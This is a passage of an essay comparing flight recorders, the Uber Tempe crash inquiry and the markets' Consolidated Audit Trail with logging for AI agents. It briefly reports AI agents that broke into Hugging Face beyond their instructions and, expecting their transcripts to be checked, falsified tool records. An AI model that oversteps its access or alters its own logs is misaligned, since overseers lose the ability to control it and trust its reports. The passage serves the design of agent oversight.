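The known incidents are a selective sample, since each became public only after somebody noticed it and a company decided to disclose it. The outside report did not cover whether these agents broke into other organizations for reasons unconnected with Hugging Face. OpenAI has searched millions of its past runs for misbehaviour, which is a better basis for estimating rates than these incidents. OpenAI's report shows how some kinds of misbehaviour changed during one of the training runs behind the research model, but it does not estimate how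 often agents in ordinary use go beyond their instructions.

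## What accident investigation in other industries shows

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show them. For airliners, the law establishes before any crash who may open the flight recorder, and regulators establish what it must contain. Cars and financial markets have some similar rules. All three industries have years of experience with automatic systems that act faster than people can follow, and their official inquiries show which causes investigators could find from a good record and which they had to find elsewhere.

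### Flight recorders and who may read them

A flight data recorder stores measurements from an aircraft's instruments, controls and engines. US rules require newer airliners to record at least 88 items, including time, altitude, airspeed, heading and the positions of the controls. The rules also set the range, accuracy and frequency of each measurement; vertical acceleration, for example, must be recorded eight times a second. The recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of operation in a case that can survive a violent impact and an hour-long fire. A separate recorder captures sound in the cockpit.

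In the United States, the recorders go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that the board looks for causes without assigning blame, and that the law bars anyone from using its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This gives companies and crews less reason to hide what they know. The law also stops the board from publishing cockpit audio, although it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. The public therefore sees much less than the investigators, who see nearly everything. Ezell and colleagues propose similar tiers of access for agents.

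Investigators of the Lion Air flight 610 crash, which killed 189 people in October 2018, combined flight recorder data with other evidence. The recorder data showed that software on the Boeing 737 MAX had repeatedly pushed the nose down, and that two sensors measuring the same angle disagreed by about 21 degrees. The recorder also held data from earlier flights, so Indonesia's investigators could see that the same fault had appeared the day before, when a different crew managed to land. They could not tell from the recorder why the sensor was wrong or why the software relied on a single sensor, so they needed repair records and Boeing's design documents.

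The main pattern was visible in the recorder's data within weeks, but a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after the same software responded to another faulty reading. As with OpenAI's alert of 27 June, people knew much of what had gone wrong and still allowed operations to continue.

Even aviation's mature investigation system can lose evidence. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder in time. It kept only the latest two hours of sound, so it recorded over the accident. Later that year, Congress ordered a move to 25-hour recorders.

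### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. At the NTSB's request, Uber played back the sensor data, and investigators built a timeline from it. The first detection came from radar and the later ones from lidar, which measures distance with laser light:

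| Seconds before impact | The software's label for Herzberg | Its prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
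| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognizes an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The software's handling of label changes was a more important fault than the wrong labels themselves, since a car should avoid a bicycle as well as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them it could not work out how the object was moving, so it usually assumed that the object was standing still. If the label then stayed at vehicle or bicycle for a moment, the software assumed that the object would follow its lane. Herzberg was walking across the road throughout, but the software kept discarding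 the positions that showed this. The design also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

The log showed the labels changing, but investigators needed the software's design to know what a label change did. An engineer reading an agent's trace needs the tool's specification for the same reason. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip and used only permitted labels, so this was what would be called a silent failure in an agent.

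Uber's design also explains the car's behavior in the last 1.2 seconds. To avoid needless hard braking after false alarms, the software delayed its emergency response for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car could not avoid a collision within the braking limits Uber had set. In such cases, the software was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to reduce the impact.

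Investigators could compare Uber's log with between 8 and 15 seconds of data stored by the Volvo's own control modules, and the two agreed on the car's movement. Uber's system switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever it was driving, so Volvo simulated what that braking would have done. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the braking system's performance somewhat. It is still a useful form of replay, because it tested a cause that nobody could have confirmed from the log alone.

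### Causes that were not in the driving log

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and the evidence for it came from other records. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. A camera inside the car recorded her placing a phone in the centre console before the trip and looking down towards it 23 times in the last three minutes. Records that police obtained from video services showed her account streaming a television programme throughout the drive.

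Investigators would have struggled to disprove her account with only the driving software's log, because it did not record where she was looking. The streaming records were particularly valuable because neither she nor Uber controlled them.

The board also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators too little, and done too little to keep them attentive while the car drove itself. Evidence about such practices has to come mainly from a company's staff and documents, because a car's sensors don't record management decisions. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's test unit had no formal safety plan or standalone safety division, and that it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

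Uber has since changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and brakes as hard as it is allowed to even when braking can only reduce the impact. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is Uber's own estimate, but the changes do address faults visible in the log. The NTSB adopted its report 20 months after the crash, while Wijk and colleagues had six days on site.

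### Recorders in ordinary cars

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. US rules do not require manufacturers to install one, but they specify what it must store if a car has one. For years, this included speed, accelerator position and braking, recorded twice a second for the five seconds before impact. A rule issued in December 2024 increases this to ten readings a second over 20 seconds for future models. Under federal law, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, so others generally need consent or a court order to retrieve it. The European Union has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024.

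These recorders would have helped little in Tempe. A five-second record would have begun after the first detection, and neither version includes the objects that automated driving software detects or how it classifies them.

A separate kind of recorder logs when an automated system is driving. UN Regulation 157, which countries including Japan and the members of the European Union apply, requires one in cars that can keep to their lane on a motorway without the driver's constant attention. The recorder must have room for at least 2,500 entries, and it notes each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or suffers a serious failure. The entries can show whether the person or the software was driving, which is important for liability, but they rarely show why the software made a mistake. California's law comes closer to what an investigator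 needs, because it requires self-driving cars on general release to keep their sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision.

The gap between these rules resembles the one in the EU AI Act's logging duties. A regulator can specify a short list of events that every manufacturer can record, but such a list tends to omit the internal state that explains a particular failure.

### Reconstructing the crash of 6 May 2010

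Financial markets are a closer comparison than aircraft or cars for agents that call other companies' tools. A single order to buy shares can pass through a broker and several exchanges, each with its own records, whereas an aircraft or a car has one main recorder.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell about 5% in five minutes and soon recovered. More than 300 shares and funds lost over 60% of their price, and some shares that had been worth $30 or more moments earlier sold for a penny. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a later date), investigated.

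Many traders suspected that buyers had suddenly withdrawn. Records of completed trades cannot confirm this, because a buyer who withdraws makes no trade. The investigators needed order books, which list every standing offer to buy or sell at each price. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the rule that grew out of this experience, explains why the existing records could not supply them:

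| Record | What it contained | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers' trading records, sent on request | Completed trades and customers' names | Orders, and usually the time of each trade |
| Clearing reports | Each day's number of trades by clearing firm | Orders, times and customers |
| Order trail for brokers (OATS) | Orders that member brokers handled | Activity on exchanges, options, and customers' identities |
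| Options exchanges' order trails | Orders for options | A common format |

When SEC staff combined the order trails, they could not reliably remove duplicates or put events from different sources in sequence. For example, if a broker's log has an order sent at 14:45:28.060 and the exchange's log has it arriving at 14:45:28.040, at least one clock is wrong. From these two entries alone, nobody can tell whether a third event at 14:45:28.050 came before or after the order.

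The staff instead bought or requested order-book data from four exchanges and had to process more than 5.3 billion records. They needed nearly five months to build an accurate picture of the share market, and that picture covered only an estimated 90% of that day's activity. The CFTC had finished analyzing the main share-index futures contract by early July, about two months after the crash.

This is a natural but imperfect comparison between one consistent record and many inconsistent ones, because the CFTC studied a single contract while the SEC had to study thousands of shares. Even with a common format, the amount of material would have accounted for some of the extra three months.

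CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published on 30 September, did answer the question about timing by showing that offers to buy had dried up in the futures market before they did in shares. Investigators had been unable to identify the cause in a preliminary report twelve days after the crash.

Even good order data did not settle who was responsible for the crash. In 2015, the US government alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to it by placing orders he meant to cancel. Later analysis of the order book at a finer timescale suggested that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. Investigators can use a shared record to agree on the sequence of events and still disagree about which events caused the failure.

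### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a single record of all orders. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) follows each order in shares and listed options from the moment a customer places it until someone executes or cancels it. Brokers and exchanges must synchronize their clocks and report the time of each step, and the system links the steps into one history.

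The first proposal required firms to report in real time, in one format, and with an identifier that stayed the same throughout an order's life. After objections about cost, the SEC's final rule let firms report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. It also allowed several formats and ways of linking events, as long as regulators ended up with complete histories in one format. WatersTechnology's *Audit Trail or Snail Trail?* reports that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers and ran OATS, had argued that real-time data was less reliable than data that somebody had checked. That was a good argument for a system used to reconstruct a crash afterward, though a system meant to stop a crash in progress would need the faster data.

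FINRA's OATS had to run more than 152 checks on each event, or over 40 billion a day, and it rejected almost 425,000 reports a day. It could return those to the firm that had made the mistake. But when one broker reported sending an order to another that had no record of receiving it, neither corrected the discrepancy. In early 2012, about 0.5% of each day's events remained unmatched because of discrepancies like this. Companies whose agents call one another's tools are likely to have the same problem, even if they all use a standard format.

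Building the CAT took far longer than anyone had planned. The SEC approved the detailed design in 2016, and the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) gives the annual running costs:

| Year | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Estimate in 2016 | $55.8 million |
| 2025 budget, as first approved | Over $248 million |
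| 2026 budget | About $156 million |

The amount of data is one reason. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times as many. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* puts the cost of building the system at over $500 million. The cost cuts for 2026 came partly from keeping data for less time and processing less of it, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). Operators of agents face the same trade-off between cost and how much trace data they keep and process.

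Cost is only one of the objections to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In *Statement On Consolidated Audit Trail Revised Funding Model*, Uyeda (2023) said he voted against a funding plan as an SEC commissioner partly because of doubts about personal data and cybersecurity. A federal court struck that plan down in July 2025. The industry group SIFMA, in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, blames the system's governance for insular decisions and large cost overruns. But Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, urged the SEC not to dismantle the CAT any further.

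The privacy objection has largely succeeded, and the SEC has stopped the collection of names, addresses and other personal details. Regulators must therefore still identify who placed an order from brokers' records, one of the older, separate sources that the CAT was supposed to replace.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take direct control of the CAT and pay for it from public funds, while firms would go on reporting much the same information (SEC, 2026). According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the agency concluded that the system was still necessary but that having 29 owners had made it hard to run. After 16 years of argument, the main disputes are about who pays for the system, who governs it and whose names it includes, which have been harder to settle than the fields and clocks.

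Some evidence suggests that the CAT is useful. In *Statement On CAT Funding*, Gensler (2023), then the SEC's chair, wrote that it had helped with a report on the frantic trading in GameStop shares in January 2021 and with the analysis of insider trading. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that it also helped with a prosecution over an alleged $47 million scheme. These examples don't show how long the same work would have taken with the older records. The GameStop report came out almost nine months after the events, although the CAT was still incomplete then. In 2012, the SEC predicted that a consolidated trail would have made the 2010 reconstruction much faster. That is likely, given how much of the five months was spent joining files, but it is still a prediction.

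### A recorder for robots

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry its own recorder, which would continuously store what the robot sensed and its relevant internal state. They argued that without such a record, investigators might be unable to discover why a robot had caused an accident. "Ethical" refers to the purpose of holding people accountable, and the device does not judge the robot's choices.

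They and several colleagues published a draft open standard in 2022 for social robots, which interact with people in places such as homes and hospitals. Under the standard, a robot logs its sensor readings, movements and control decisions, with the time of each. The decisions are the most important addition, because a record of movement alone would show that a robot stopped but not whether it had detected a person or lost power.

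The group also worked through an imagined accident with a robot that assists an elderly woman in her home, to show how investigators would combine the recorder's data with interviews and other evidence. Such an exercise can expose missing fields and unclear responsibilities, but it cannot show that the recorder improves an investigation.

### Whether recorders make anything safer

Recorders might improve safety by helping investigators find causes that manufacturers then fix, or by leading people to behave more carefully because they know a device is recording them.

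The second effect is easier to measure. Wouters and Bos (2000) compared commercial fleet vehicles with data recorders to similar vehicles without them, 840 in all, and estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20%. The drivers knew about the recorders, so the result mostly reflects a change in their behaviour rather than better investigations. Managers who agree to such a trial may also pay more attention to safety in other ways.

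An agent might not respond to being recorded the way a driver does. In the Hugging Face case, agents that believed software would check their transcripts falsified some of their tool records. An agent that knows it is being recorded may therefore make the record less accurate, unless it has no way to alter it.

The benefit from better investigations is much harder to isolate. Flying has become far safer since airliners began to carry recorders, but over the same decades airlines also gained more reliable engines, better navigation, warnings about nearby terrain and improved training. Recorders probably contributed to some of those advances by showing which problems to fix. But regulators required recorders across whole fleets, so there was no comparable group of airliners without them. Nor did any of the inquiries described here measure how much time a recorder saved. The case for recorders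 rests on individual investigations such as Lion Air and Tempe, where investigators probably could not have found the software's part in the accident without recorded data.

### What software agents could borrow

Fixed fields also work well in agent logs for the parts of a run that have a definite structure, such as tool calls. Flight recorder rules also state the range and precision of every measurement, so investigators don't have to guess what a number means. The fifty-cent refund happened because a tool definition lacked that information.

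When more than one machine is involved, a shared clock is needed to put events in order. The SEC could not sequence events from separate order trails, and Wijk and colleagues had to estimate when agents had acted. Recording accurate timestamps at the time takes far less effort than reconstructing them later, so this is probably the easiest improvement for operators to make.

Agent logs also need protected storage, as aircraft recorders do, but against deletion, overwriting and changes by the agent or its owner rather than fire and water. A second record held by another party is valuable too, as in the Tempe inquiry, where data from the Volvo modules confirmed Uber's data and the streaming services' records contradicted the operator's account.

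Independent access for investigators is the feature most clearly missing for software agents. The NTSB can open an inquiry and publish its findings without a company's permission. But it still relied on Uber to play back and explain data in Uber's own format, so legal authority works best when the company must also document its records in advance.

Other advantages of these industries will be harder to copy. A flight recorder needs to record only about 88 items because an aircraft's motion depends on a limited number of physical quantities, and investigators can check a doubtful reading against the laws of physics. An agent's behaviour may depend on any sentence in its input, and no regulator can list those sentences beforehand. Logs therefore have to keep the text itself, which raises the privacy and volume problems that the CAT has faced with much simpler data.

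Aircraft designs also change slowly. An airliner design may stay in service for decades, so lessons from one crash can protect thousands of similar aircraft. AI companies replace their models within months, so an inquiry as long as the one in Tempe might well end after the model it examined was retired. Findings about tools, permissions and supervision will probably stay useful longer, because companies often keep those when they change models.

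Finally, an airliner crash or a collapse in share prices is obvious before anyone searches the records, whereas a silent failure such as the fifty-cent refund is not.
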